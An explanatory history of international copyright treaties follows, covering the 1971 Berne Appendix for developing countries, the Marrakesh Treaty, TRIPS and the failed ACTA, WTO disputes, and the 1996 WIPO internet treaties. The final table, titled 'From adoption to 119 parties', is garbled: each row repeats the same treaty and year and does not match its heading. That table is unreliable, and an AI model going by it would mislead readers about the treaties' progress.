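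A committee of the Berne Union recognised as early as December 1967 that the Protocol would deter ratification. After a study group met in Washington in 1969, the parties to the Berne Convention and the Universal Copyright Convention held simultaneous revision conferences in Paris from 5 to 24 July 1971. According to Ricketson, the United States played an important part in resolving the crisis, although it belonged only to the Universal Copyright Convention.

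The Berne conference kept the Stockholm copyright articles and replaced the Protocol with an Appendix. The Appendix dropped the shorter copyright terms and the broad exception for education, but still allowed compulsory licences in developing countries under stricter conditions. The other conference added almost identical licences to the Universal Copyright Convention and let developing countries leave the Berne Union without losing protection under the Universal Convention.

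Under Article 28(2) of the Paris Act, the copyright articles could take effect only once five members of the Union had accepted them and France, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States were bound by the revised Universal Copyright Convention.

The Act does not explain why it names these four countries. They were major publishers in English, French and Spanish, languages that many developing countries used in schools and universities. The clause probably reassured developing countries that they would not lose the Stockholm Protocol before the four had accepted compulsory licences under another treaty. It also let the United States delay a revision of the Berne Convention, which it had not joined.

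According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Paris Act relating to the Berne Convention* (1980), West Germany supplied the fifth acceptance in October 1973, but the revised Universal Copyright Convention did not bind all four countries until 10 July 1974. The copyright articles took effect three months later, on 10 October. The four-country clause therefore delayed them by about nine months.

Britain responded very differently than it had to Stockholm. On 27 September 1971, two months after the Paris conference, it declared that developing countries could use the Appendix for British works, even though it had not accepted the Paris Act's copyright articles.

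### How to obtain a licence under the Appendix

The government of a developing country must first declare that it will use the Appendix. Declarations last until the end of a fixed ten-year period, the first of which ended in October 1984, and governments can renew them. A local publisher can then apply for a licence to translate or reprint a foreign book, as follows:

1. The publisher waits for a set period after the book's first publication. A translation licence is available only if the owner has not published a translation in the local language, or if every edition is out of print. A reprint licence is available only if the owner has not supplied copies at a normal local price, or has stopped supplying them for six months.
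2. The publisher asks the owner for permission and informs an international or national information centre. If it cannot find the owner, it must send copies of the application by registered airmail to the original publisher and any designated centre.
3. In most cases, the publisher then waits again. If the owner supplies the missing translation or copies during this time, the authority cannot grant the licence.
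4. The national authority grants a licence, which does not stop others from obtaining one for the same book. The publisher must pay a royalty in line with those that publishers in the two countries normally negotiate.

| Type of licence | Wait after first publication | Further wait after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into a language in general use in a developed member | 3 years | 6 months |
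| Translation into any other language | 1 year | 9 months |
| Reprint of a work on science, mathematics or technology | 3 years | 6 months |
| Reprint of fiction, poetry, drama, music or an art book | 7 years | 3 months if the owner cannot be found |
| Reprint of any other work | 5 years | 3 months if the owner cannot be found |

Translations under these licences must be for teaching, scholarship or research. Reprints must be for "systematic instructional activities".

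Suppose a London firm published a chemistry textbook in January 1980, and a publisher in Niger wanted to translate it into Hausa for use in schools. Niger had made the necessary declaration. The publisher could ask the firm for permission in January 1981 and, if refused, obtain a licence nine months later, in October. If the firm published its own Hausa edition in the meantime, the application would fail.

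The licence would still be risky. The publisher could not export copies to Nigeria, where many more people speak Hausa than in Niger. If the London firm later published a similar Hausa translation at a normal local price, the licence would end, although the publisher could sell its remaining copies.

### A necessary compromise or an empty promise

By early 1980, the United Nations Treaty Series listed only four countries that had declared they would use these licences: Mexico, Niger, Suriname and Tunisia. There were later declarations, but KEI describes the Appendix as rarely used and widely criticised for its complicated procedures. It is hard to know how many licences have been issued, because the Appendix does not require governments to report them to WIPO.

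Olian had expected some of these difficulties, and in 1974 recommended a central clearing house through which local publishers could reach foreign owners, and an international fund to help countries that could not easily pay royalties in foreign currency. Neither became part of the Appendix. Many developing countries also lacked translators, printers and affordable paper, which a licence could not provide.

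Fear of a compulsory licence may have led some foreign publishers to sell cheaper copies or agree to local editions, so a low number of licences does not by itself prove that the Appendix failed. But the procedure was so slow that the threat was weak.

Supporters of the 1971 settlement can point out that it kept the Union together. No country left over the dispute, and membership kept growing. The settlement also saved the general right of reproduction and the other improvements made at Stockholm. Olian thought it balanced the two sides' interests much better than the Protocol had.

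Critics of the settlement, including KEI, which campaigns for wider access to knowledge, judge it by whether students got cheaper books and conclude that it achieved little. They say developing countries gave up the broad exception for education in return for licences that were too slow and uncertain for most publishers.

Some compromise was necessary in 1971, because developing countries could not make Britain or France accept the Protocol. The alternative was probably deadlock, with most members still applying the 1948 text. But a less burdensome Appendix might have been possible. The export ban and the owner's right to end a licence made it hard for a local publisher to recover its costs, even if it was willing to pay a normal royalty.

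### Exceptions return to WIPO's agenda

The Stockholm conference also adopted a general rule on exceptions, known to lawyers as the three-step test and now in Article 9(2) of the Convention. A state may allow copying without permission in "certain special cases", as long as this does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests.

The experts who prepared the rule had considered listing the permitted exceptions. According to KEI, they feared that governments would adopt every exception on the list and stop paying authors for uses that had earned them money. Their survey of existing national exceptions included braille copies and recordings for blind people. Under the three-step test, states could keep such exceptions, but no state had to adopt them. The main exception the Convention required was for quotation.

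For the next three decades, WIPO's copyright treaties mainly strengthened rights. In 2004 Chile asked WIPO's copyright committee, the SCCR, to discuss exceptions for education, libraries and people with disabilities. In 2007 WIPO's members adopted a Development Agenda of 45 recommendations, which gave developing countries more support for raising such issues.

Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay proposed a treaty for blind readers in 2009, using a draft by the World Blind Union. The African Group wanted a broader treaty that also covered education, libraries and archives. The committee kept these subjects on its agenda but moved ahead first with the proposal for blind readers.

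### The Marrakesh Treaty

The World Blind Union estimated that fewer than one in ten published books were available in a form that blind people could read. National exceptions allowed charities in some countries to make braille or audio copies, but often not to send them abroad. If a charity in Madrid recorded a Spanish novel, a library for blind people in Montevideo might have to record it again.

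Governments adopted the Marrakesh Treaty on 27 June 2013. It covers books and other works in the form of text, musical notation and related illustrations, including audiobooks. It benefits people who are blind or visually impaired, people with reading disabilities such as dyslexia, and people who cannot hold a book because of a physical disability.

Each party must let approved non-profit organisations make accessible copies without the copyright owner's permission (Article 4). It must also let them send those copies to organisations or eligible readers in other member countries (Article 5) and allow imports (Article 6). The library in Montevideo can therefore request the recording from Madrid without a waiting period or an application to the publisher.

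The treaty lets a country require payment to copyright owners and limit its domestic exception to books that readers cannot buy in a suitable format on reasonable terms. It does not extend the Berne Convention's exceptions for translation, so it gives little help to blind readers whose language has few books.

Ricketson points out that the Berne Convention mainly governs the treatment of foreign works, whereas the Marrakesh Treaty requires exceptions in "national copyright laws". This wording suggests that the exceptions must also apply to works by a country's own authors. *Universalism in International Copyright Law as Seen through the Lens of Marrakesh* (2022) notes that many commentators see the treaty as a new direction in copyright law, and that some call it the "Marrakesh Miracle".

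### How the opposition weakened

Publishers' associations and the American film industry resisted the Marrakesh Treaty or tried to narrow it. They worried more about the precedent it would set for other compulsory exceptions than about lost sales to blind readers. In 2010 the United States and the European Union proposed non-binding texts instead.

Several things weakened resistance to a binding treaty. Organisations of blind people campaigned for years, and the musician Stevie Wonder addressed WIPO's members in 2010. The European Parliament pressed the European Commission to support a binding treaty, and in late 2012 the EU's governments authorised the Commission to negotiate one. That December, WIPO's members agreed to hold the conference.

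The drafters also addressed some of the opponents' concerns by leaving out films, restricting copying to approved organisations and eligible readers, and repeating the three-step test. Domestic law was a smaller obstacle than for the Stockholm Protocol. The United States had already allowed organisations to make accessible copies for about twenty years, so in 2018 Congress mainly needed to add rules on importing and exporting them.

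The Marrakesh Treaty took effect on 30 September 2016, three months after the twentieth ratification. Most of its early parties were developing countries. The European Union joined in 2018, after its court settled a dispute over whether the EU could ratify without its member states, and the United States followed in 2019. By 2022 the treaty covered more than a hundred countries.

Libraries use the Marrakesh Treaty to exchange accessible books across borders, drawing on a shared catalogue of several hundred thousand titles run by the Accessible Books Consortium, a partnership led by WIPO. But the size of the catalogue does not show how many people receive books, and the treaty does not require governments to count those people. Joining may also have little effect until a country changes its law. Nigeria, for example, ratified in 2017 but did not update its copyright act to match until 2023.

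The broader exceptions that the African Group wanted have made much less progress, and the committee is still discussing them alongside the broadcasting treaty. Publishers could lose more sales from these exceptions than from the Marrakesh treaty, because schools and universities are the main market for textbooks, whereas few publishers had ever sold many books in braille.

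## Copyright moves into trade law: TRIPS and the failure of ACTA

In 1994 governments made copyright part of the agreements that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) required every WTO member to follow most of the Berne Convention and allowed trade sanctions against members that did not. In 2011 a much smaller group signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which set stricter enforcement rules but never took effect.

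### Why exporters left WIPO

By the early 1980s, countries that exported books, films and music had little hope of getting stronger rules at WIPO. After the deadlock over developing countries, another unanimous revision of the Berne Convention looked unlikely. Talks on patents had also failed by 1985. *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010), a study of American policy, explains that developing countries wanted easier compulsory licences for medicines, while developed countries came to want stronger patents.

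The Berne Convention also had almost no means of enforcement. It makes pirated copies liable to seizure (Article 16) but hardly mentions courts or penalties. Article 33 lets members take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but none has ever done so.

WIPO dealt only with intellectual property, so a country that imported most of its books had little to gain there by accepting stricter copyright. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which then governed world trade, covered many kinds of goods. During the Uruguay Round of GATT negotiations, from 1986 to 1994, Indonesia could accept copyright rules it disliked in return for easier sales of clothing to Europe and the United States.

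### The industry coalition and Section 301

American companies had tried this route before. Near the end of the previous GATT round, in the late 1970s, the jeans maker Levi Strauss started a campaign for a code against counterfeit goods. The proposal came too late, and too few governments supported it.

The film and publishing industries turned to Congress instead. In 1983 Jack Valenti, head of the Motion Picture Association of America, secured a law that denied tariff concessions to Caribbean countries that pirated American works. The next year Congress attached a similar condition to its tariff concessions for developing countries in general. It also made weak protection of intellectual property a ground for action under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the American government retaliate against foreign practices it considers unfair.

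Film companies and publishers then formed the International Intellectual Property Alliance, which represented more than 1,500 firms. It supplied estimates of piracy losses to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates trade agreements. Sell cautions that such industry estimates may have been too high, because the companies wanted the government to act on them.

The copyright industries did not want a worldwide agreement at first. They mainly wanted other countries to enforce existing laws, and found Section 301 fast and flexible. They also feared that negotiators would give up copyright protection in exchange for something else. Patent-owning companies such as Pfizer needed new laws abroad and preferred the GATT. After bad-tempered meetings with the trade representative's office, the copyright industries agreed to support the GATT plan, provided that the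 United States kept Section 301.

Other exporting countries also had to agree. In early 1986 the trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, complained to the heads of Pfizer and IBM that European and Japanese governments were "under no pressure from their industry". The two executives recruited others to form the Intellectual Property Committee, a group of about a dozen large American companies that sought support abroad. *Private Power, Public Law*, an earlier book by Sell, treats this committee as the central player in the history of TRIPS.

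India and Brazil opposed the plan, while the United States kept pressing individual countries. In 1988 it imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines. That year Congress also created Special 301, which requires the trade representative to name the worst offenders annually and normally open an investigation within 30 days. For some developing countries, a worldwide agreement with its own dispute procedure began to look safer than facing the United States alone.

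### Forum shifting

In *Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles*, a 2000 book chapter, Braithwaite and Drahos use the term forum shifting for three strategies available to a state: moving an agenda from one organisation to another, abandoning an organisation, and pursuing the same agenda in several organisations at once. They also describe forum blocking, in which a powerful state keeps an organisation from taking up a subject.

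In their account, forum shifting became important only after the Second World War, when there were enough international bodies to choose from, and the United States used it most. The 1930s dispute over performers' rights, in which the International Labour Organization and the Italian government sponsored rival drafts, is an earlier, smaller example.

The move to the GATT combined two of the strategies. Exporters took their main demands to the trade talks but did not abandon WIPO, which now had to compete for their attention. Gagliani (2020) argues that WIPO and the WTO depend on each other more than the usual account of a shift from one to the other suggests. TRIPS supports this view, because most of its copyright rules come from a treaty that WIPO administers. Exporters also returned to WIPO in 1996 for new rules on the internet.

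Weaker states can also change forums. After 1994, developing countries and campaign groups that disliked TRIPS took their objections to bodies working on public health, biodiversity, plant genetic resources and human rights. Legal scholars call this regime shifting. These bodies could produce new treaties, declarations and recommendations that supported a narrower reading of TRIPS, though they could not repeal it.

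### What TRIPS requires

Ministers signed TRIPS in Marrakesh on 15 April 1994, and it took effect on 1 January 1995. Article 9(1) requires WTO members to comply with Articles 1 to 21 of the 1971 text of the Berne Convention and its Appendix for developing countries. A WTO member that has never joined the Convention must therefore still apply its main rules.

The same paragraph excludes moral rights. This suited the United States, which had avoided adding them to its law when it joined the Berne Convention. So France cannot complain to the WTO that American law gives film directors too little protection against the alteration of their films.

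| Subject | Berne Convention, 1971 text | TRIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programs | Not mentioned | Protected as literary works (Article 10(1)) |
| Databases | Covers collections of literary or artistic works, such as anthologies | Covers original selections or arrangements of any data (Article 10(2)) |
| Commercial rental | No general right | A right for computer programs and, with an exception, films (Article 11) |
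| Performers and record producers | Not covered | Protection for at least 50 years (Article 14) |
| Enforcement | Seizure of pirated copies | Court orders, damages, border controls and criminal penalties (Articles 41 to 61) |
| Disputes between states | International Court of Justice, with an opt-out | WTO dispute settlement (Article 64) |

Countries need not grant the rental right for films unless rental has led to so much copying that it materially harms the owner's right of reproduction. Developing countries generally had until 2000 to apply the agreement. The least developed countries received ten years, and the WTO has since extended their deadline to July 2034.

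The greatest change was in how states settle disputes. Under the old GATT, a country that lost a case could block the ruling. Under the WTO's rules, a panel of experts hears the complaint, either side can appeal on points of law, and the final ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, opposes it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to withdraw trade benefits of equal value.

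Retaliation does not have to involve the subject of the dispute. A country that tolerated book piracy could face higher tariffs on its shoes. A small country can also use copyright as leverage. In 2013 the WTO authorised Antigua and Barbuda to suspend protection of American intellectual property, up to a value of $21 million a year, because the United States had not complied with a ruling on online gambling.

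### Background music in American bars

The European Union's complaint about Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act shows how this procedure works against a large economy. In 1998 Congress let many shops, bars and restaurants play music from radio or television without paying songwriters. Bars and restaurants smaller than 3,750 square feet and shops smaller than 2,000 square feet qualified regardless of the equipment they used. Larger businesses qualified if they limited their loudspeakers and screens.

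If a small bar in Chicago plays a radio station that broadcasts an Irish composer's song, the composer can collect a royalty from the station but not from the bar. Article 11bis of the Berne Convention gives authors a separate right over playing broadcasts through loudspeakers in public. Irish songwriters' objections led to the European complaint, which the WTO panel's report, *United States - Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act*, dates to 26 January 1999.

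The United States relied on Article 13 of TRIPS, which extends the Berne Convention's three-step test from copying to exceptions from copyright in general.

As KEI explains, the panel accepted that Berne members had always allowed minor exceptions to the right of public performance, some of which required no payment. It rejected the European argument that this permission covered only exceptions that existed in 1967. But it found the exemption for businesses too broad, because it covered most American bars and restaurants and nearly half of all shops. The panel upheld a narrower exemption for places that used a single ordinary household receiver.

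USTR's *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act* gives the later history of the case:

- **July 2000.** WTO members adopted the panel's report, and the United States said it would respect its obligations.
- **July 2001.** The original deadline for compliance passed, after members had agreed to extend it to the end of the year at the latest.
- **November 2001.** Arbitrators valued the European loss at $1.1 million a year.
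- **January 2002.** The European Union asked for permission to retaliate. The United States challenged the details, and both sides later suspended the proceedings to negotiate.
- **June 2003.** The two sides announced a temporary settlement. The United States paid $3.3 million, three years' worth of losses, into a fund for projects that benefit music copyright holders.
- **December 2004.** The settlement expired.

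Congress has still not changed the law. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the government promised to "continue to confer" with the European Union and Congress. The European Union replied in July that it would like to resolve the case "as soon as possible", according to its diplomatic service's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026). At the arbitrators' rate, the losses since the settlement expired would total about $24 million.

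The United States could ignore the ruling because the penalty was so small. Changing the law would have angered restaurant owners nationwide, while European retaliation could not have exceeded $1.1 million a year. Other members have complied with copyright rulings. In 2009 a panel found that China wrongly denied copyright to works its censors had banned, and China amended its law the next year. China gave up little by doing so, however, because it could still ban the works.

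### The empty Appellate Body

A country that loses a WTO case can now avoid the ruling more easily, by appealing it. The Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members to hear each appeal. The United States has blocked new appointments, and since 11 December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear any. A losing country can still file an appeal, and the panel's ruling cannot take effect while that appeal is pending.

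If the European Union won a new copyright case against the United States, the United States could therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved. It did this in February 2026 in a dispute over clean energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States refused and said the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations members had never agreed to. In April, the United States had also argued that limits on the WTO's judges protect it from rules Congress has not approved.

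Some members have agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators instead, so copyright complaints between them can still lead to a binding ruling. These members include the European Union, China, Japan and Brazil, but not the United States or India. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled largely in the European Union's favour in a TRIPS case about Chinese court orders in patent disputes.

The obligations in TRIPS remain in force despite the paralysis. Most members have written them into national law, and copyright owners can still sue infringers in national courts. But a government that weakens its copyright law now has less reason to fear a WTO case, especially if it has not joined the arbitration arrangement.

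### The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement

By the mid-2000s, exporters considered the enforcement rules in TRIPS too weak. Developing countries resisted stricter rules at both WIPO and the WTO, so a group of mostly developed countries negotiated ACTA outside both. *ACTA and Its Complex Politics* (Yu, 2011) calls this the "country club" approach. Formal talks began in June 2008 and took eleven rounds.

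ACTA would have required its parties to let courts consider a product's retail price when setting damages (Article 9) and to let customs officers detain suspect imports without waiting for a complaint (Article 16). It also contained a section on infringement over the internet (Article 27).

The negotiators did not publish an official draft until April 2010, after several leaks. Some leaked proposals had raised fears that internet providers would have to disconnect customers accused of piracy. The final text did not require this, but the secrecy had already damaged trust. China and India complained at the WTO in June 2010 that ACTA would upset the balance in TRIPS. Francis Gurry, then head of WIPO, criticised countries for seeking solutions outside the multilateral system.

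Australia, Canada, Japan, Morocco, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed ACTA in Japan on 1 October 2011. The European Union and 22 of its member states followed in January 2012. Large protests began in Poland and spread across Europe, and about 2.8 million people signed a petition against the agreement. On 4 July 2012 the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

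The vote kept the European Union out of ACTA but did not by itself prevent the agreement from taking effect. ACTA needed only six ratifications. Mexico signed later that month, bringing the number of signatories outside the EU to nine, but only Japan ratified the agreement.

### Why TRIPS lasted

Yu borrows a theory from the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who uses the costs of adopting an international standard to predict what kind will emerge. If the costs are low for both the great powers and other countries, a common standard emerges, such as the minimum rules of TRIPS in Yu's example. If the costs are low for the great powers but high for other countries, the great powers form a club.

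This explains why ACTA became a club but not why so many countries accepted TRIPS. Sell calls the changes that TRIPS required in many countries "profound and costly". Trade better explains why they accepted it, because a country that refused TRIPS could not join the WTO and so gave up secure access to export markets. After TRIPS, South Korea and Singapore, which had resisted American pressure over copyright in the 1980s, joined the Berne Convention in 1996 and 1998 respectively.

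ACTA offered no comparable benefit. A country that stayed out lost no export markets, and the developed countries that joined already had many of the laws it required. Legislators could also reject ACTA by itself, whereas rejecting TRIPS would have meant rejecting the whole WTO package. The small membership made negotiations easier, but it left out China, the largest source of counterfeit goods.

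Public opposition also contributed to ACTA's failure. TRIPS mainly concerned governments and companies when ministers signed it, but many Europeans in 2012 saw ACTA as a threat to their own use of the internet. Negotiating ACTA more openly might have reduced the protests, but it would not have given other countries a reason to join.

### Consent under pressure

Critics of TRIPS argue that the way it gained its wide membership made it less legitimate. Many developing countries accepted copyright and patent rules they had opposed at WIPO, some under threat of American sanctions. Sell finds that TRIPS transferred substantial income from developing countries to companies in rich ones. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati, a prominent supporter of free trade, complained that the WTO had become a "royalty collection agency".

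Defenders reply that trade agreements always combine gains and losses. Developing countries obtained lower tariffs, an end to textile quotas and extra time to comply. TRIPS also allows some flexibility. KEI notes, for example, that Article 44(2) lets a country in some cases require payment instead of a court order to stop infringement.

The critics are right that accepting TRIPS did not mean agreeing with its rules. Developing countries kept contesting them in other forums, and in 2001 they won a WTO declaration confirming their right to protect public health. But their consent still had some value, because they would otherwise have faced Section 301 without any neutral procedure.

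That protection is now much weaker. In November 2026 Brazil asked the WTO for a panel to examine American duties, including one of 25 per cent that followed a Section 301 investigation. The United States objected, which can delay a panel but cannot prevent one. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

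## The internet and the two WIPO treaties of 1996

In August 1991 Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, invited outsiders to try the World Wide Web. On 20 December 1996, governments meeting in Geneva adopted two treaties that applied copyright and related rights to online use. The WIPO Copyright Treaty covers authors, and the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty covers performers and record producers. Both took effect in 2002. The negotiators agreed on a right over works offered online and on legal protection for digital locks. They dropped a proposed article on temporary copies and a proposed third treaty on databases.

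### From a Berne protocol to a digital agenda

The talks grew out of a 1989 decision by the Berne Union to have a committee of experts consider a protocol to the Berne Convention, mainly to settle points on which the 1971 text was unclear. The committee first met in November 1991. WIPO's *Basic Proposal for the Substantive Provisions of the Treaty on Certain Questions* (1996), the draft that later went to the Geneva conference, gives this history. In 1992 the members gave the committee a list of ten subjects, which included computer programs, rental, satellite broadcasting and the term of protection for photographs, but not computer networks.

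The members set up a second committee, for performers and record producers. The experts had first discussed covering record producers in the Berne protocol, which would have reopened the old dispute over whether recordings belong in a treaty for authors.

Progress was slow. The Berne committee did not meet between June 1993 and December 1994 while governments completed the TRIPS Agreement, which settled several of the same questions.

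The internet reached the agenda mainly through the United States. In September 1995 a working group led by Bruce Lehman, the commissioner of patents and trademarks, published a report on copyright and computer networks known as the White Paper. It argued that a temporary copy in a computer's memory already counted as a copy under American law, and it asked Congress to treat transmitting a work over a network as distributing copies of it. The law professor Pamela Samuelson objected in *The Copyright Grab* (1996) that this would give owners control over every use of a work in digital form, because a computer cannot display a text without copying it.

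The Senate received a bill based on the White Paper that same month. According to the copyright scholar Peter Jaszi, in an account published by the Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2001), the administration released the White Paper in Geneva and Washington simultaneously because it wanted the paper to be a model for international rules. The American delegation then asked WIPO to add a "digital agenda" to the talks and to hold a diplomatic conference before the end of 1996. Negotiators therefore had about fifteen months to deal with the internet.

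The bill stalled in Washington in 1996, largely because telephone companies and internet providers feared liability for what their customers did. The administration kept pressing its proposals in Geneva.

### Why governments wrote new treaties

The Berne Union had 119 members in August 1996, and any one of them could have blocked a revision by voting against it. A special agreement under Article 20 avoided that veto. The Copyright Treaty therefore "updates (but does not formally revise)" the Berne Convention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Intellectual Property Organization Copyright Treaty*.

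The drafters dropped the word "protocol" because states could join the Copyright Treaty without belonging to the Berne Union. But every party must comply with Articles 1 to 21 of the 1971 Berne text and its Appendix. Unlike TRIPS, the treaty includes moral rights. According to WIPO's notes, this is because the treaty is not limited to trade.

This rule also applies to states that never accepted the 1971 text. The Bahamas was still bound by the 1948 Act in 2023. When it joined the Copyright Treaty in 2026, it agreed to follow the copyright articles of the 1971 text without having to ratify that text.

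Jukka Liedes of Finland, who chaired the experts, drafted three treaties, one for authors, one for performers and record producers, and one for databases. A single text would have raised "political and doctrinal considerations", and governments would have had to consider the whole text before ratifying any part. Separate drafts also let the conference drop one subject without endangering the others.

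### The Geneva conference

The conference opened on 2 December 1996 and spent its first days on procedure. Delegates argued over when the European Community could vote on behalf of its member states, and then over who should hold the conference's offices. According to the minutes published by WIPO, they had still not elected a president by the morning of 5 December.

They then removed or weakened much of the draft for authors:

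| Subject | Draft of August 1996 | Treaty of December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary copies | Count as reproduction; exceptions optional | No article; a statement on digital storage |
| Digital locks | Ban on devices and services that defeat them | General duty to protect locks against circumvention |
| Imports of lawful copies | Two options, one with a right to block imports | Left to each state |
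| Compulsory licences | End to certain licences | No change |

The United States and the European Community hoped to gain rights they had failed to get in TRIPS, according to a report from Geneva by Third World Network. Developing countries resisted partly because they feared that new copyright rules would set a precedent for a review of TRIPS planned for 2000. Some of the strongest opposition came from American industries that disagreed with each other.

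### Making works available on demand

The Berne Convention's rights over communication to the public covered performances of music and plays, recitations, films and broadcasts, but not written text unless someone recited it. If a website posted a novel, the author could object to the copying, but the Convention gave the author no clear right to control the text's transmission to readers.

Article 8 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty (WIPO, 1996) gives authors of every kind of work the exclusive right to authorise communication to the public. This includes making a work available so that people can reach it "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them". Putting a work online without permission infringes this right, even if nobody downloads it. This part of the article does not cover broadcasting, because the audience cannot choose the time.

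Governments agreed that authors should control online access to their works, but they classified online transmission differently. The White Paper treated it as distribution, while the European Community treated it as communication and proposed the wording that became Article 8. If the treaty had prescribed one category, some governments would have had to reorganise their copyright laws before joining.

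The compromise, which copyright lawyers call the umbrella solution, described the act in neutral terms and let each state decide which right covered it. WIPO's draft described "communication" as a "bridging term" between national laws. During the conference, the American delegation said that a state could meet the obligation through other exclusive rights, and no delegation objected.

The umbrella solution made agreement easier but left some differences in place. Suppose a student puts a song in a folder that anyone online can open, and the record company cannot prove that anyone downloaded it. Under the European Union's copyright directive of 2001, offering the song is enough to infringe. The United States relied on its existing rights instead of adding a separate one, and American courts have disagreed about whether an offer without a proven download counts as distribution.

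### Locks and labels

Publishers and record companies had begun to use encryption and other technical measures to stop copying, but anyone who learned how to defeat them could share the method online. The August draft would have required states to outlaw the import, manufacture and distribution of any device whose "primary purpose or primary effect" was to defeat such measures, if the supplier knew or should have known that it would be used for infringement.

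The final Article 11 is shorter and less specific. States must provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against breaking the locks that authors use to protect their rights. The duty covers only locks that restrict acts neither the author nor the law permits. The treaty does not require a state to punish a reader who breaks the lock on an electronic book to copy a passage that the law allows her to quote.

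Article 11 does not mention circumvention devices. Supporters of a ban on them argue that protection cannot be adequate if shops may sell them, since few people can break a digital lock without one. Opponents reply that the conference considered a device ban and did not adopt it.

Article 12 protects rights management information, which means electronic details attached to a work, such as the author's name, the owner, the terms of use or an identifying number. For example, a picture agency might embed a photographer's name and a licence number in an image file. A website that strips out these details to hide an unauthorised copy would break the rule. The agency does not have to add them, and an agreed statement bars states from using Article 12 to bring back formalities.

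### Exceptions and agreed statements

Article 10 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty applies the three-step test to exceptions from all the rights in the treaty and in the Berne Convention, as TRIPS does for all the rights it covers. The notes to the August draft warned that even minor exceptions could weaken protection online and that some existing national exceptions would fail the test. For the experts' session that February, no government had proposed anything on exceptions.

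The conference softened this approach in an agreed statement, an interpretation that delegates adopt alongside a treaty. The statement allows states to carry their existing exceptions into the digital environment, extend them "appropriately" and devise new ones. Delegates also added a paragraph to the preamble about balancing authors' rights with education, research and access to information, a balance the draft preamble had not mentioned.

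Agreed statements let delegates record an understanding that they could not, or did not want to, write into an article, but they carry less weight than an article. Third World Network reports that the European Community nevertheless saw political value in the agreed statement on reproduction, which replaced the most disputed article in the draft.

### The article on temporary copies

A computer that displays a web page copies it into memory, and the machines that relay the page make copies too. Article 7 of the draft would have confirmed that authors' right of reproduction covered all these copies, "whether permanent or temporary". Its second paragraph would have let states exempt transient copies and copies that only made a work visible, provided that the author or the law allowed the use of the work.

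Liedes argued that Berne members already interpreted the reproduction right in different ways, and that some uses might come to depend entirely on temporary copies. Streaming a film, for example, need not leave a lasting copy on the viewer's computer. He thought the right should be broad, with exceptions to remove its unwanted effects.

Internet providers objected that their machines made such copies automatically for every customer. Because the exceptions were optional, a provider could have been exempt in one country and liable in another for the same traffic. The New York Times (1996) reported that telephone companies, internet providers and free speech advocates persuaded negotiators to delete the article in an "11th-hour deal".

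In its place, the conference adopted a statement that the reproduction right and its exceptions "fully apply in the digital environment" and that storing a work in digital form in an electronic medium is reproduction. The European Community had proposed a similar statement in May that referred to "permanent or temporary storage", but the final version omits those words. It clearly covers a file saved on a disk, but lawyers still disagree about whether it covers a copy that lasts seconds in a computer's memory. Delegates adopted the sentence on storage by majority vote, which weakens its authority as an agreed interpretation.

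At a press briefing after the conference, Lehman distanced the United States from the failed proposals and attributed them to the committee of experts. This was misleading, because the White Paper had taken the same position on temporary copies and, according to the notes to the draft, the right to block imports followed an American proposal.

### The database treaty

Copyright protects a database only if the selection or arrangement of its contents is original. In 1991 the United States Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory for this reason. The third draft, WIPO's *Basic Proposal for the Substantive Provisions of the Treaty on Intellectual Property* (1996), would have protected databases because of the investment in making them, even if they were unoriginal.

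The European Community had created a fifteen-year database right in March 1996, but generally withheld it from foreign companies unless their countries offered comparable protection. An international treaty would have spread the European rule to other countries and given American database companies access to it.

American scientists feared that the new database right would restrict their use of data. In comments from November 1996, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, asked the American government to seek the database treaty's removal from the agenda (EFF, *WIPO Archive*). Many governments also objected in Geneva. The New York Times reported that the American delegation gave up the treaty, which would have covered information such as sports scores, to make agreement on the other texts possible.

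Accounts differ on the main reason the conference did not adopt a database treaty. Third World Network emphasises the protests in the United States, while the Congressional Research Service (1998) cites a lack of time at the conference and many countries' complaints of inadequate preparation. These explanations are compatible, since WIPO had published the draft only at the end of August, and domestic opposition made it harder for the American delegation to insist on the treaty. WIPO planned further work on databases, but governments have never adopted a treaty on them.

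### Performers and record producers

The European Commission (1998) explains that the Performances and Phonograms Treaty gives performers and record producers exclusive rights to copy, distribute and commercially rent out their recordings, and to make them available online. Performers and producers can also claim payment when broadcasters play commercial records, although a state may refuse or limit this right. The minimum term is fifty years, as in TRIPS.

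Performers gained more than record producers did from the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty, because it gave performers rights that they could license or sell, which the Rome Convention had not required. It also gave them moral rights and covered performers of folklore. But these rights apply only to sound.

The United States could keep protecting recordings through copyright law, since the treaty does not require states to use a particular type of law. The treaty took effect on 20 May 2002, according to the text published by WIPO (1996).

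### From adoption to 119 parties

| Point reached | Text | Year | Years since 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mention | WIPO Copyright Treaty | 1996 | 5 |
| First binding duty | WIPO Copyright Treaty | 1996 | 5 |
| Full protection | WIPO Copyright Treaty | 1996 | 5 |
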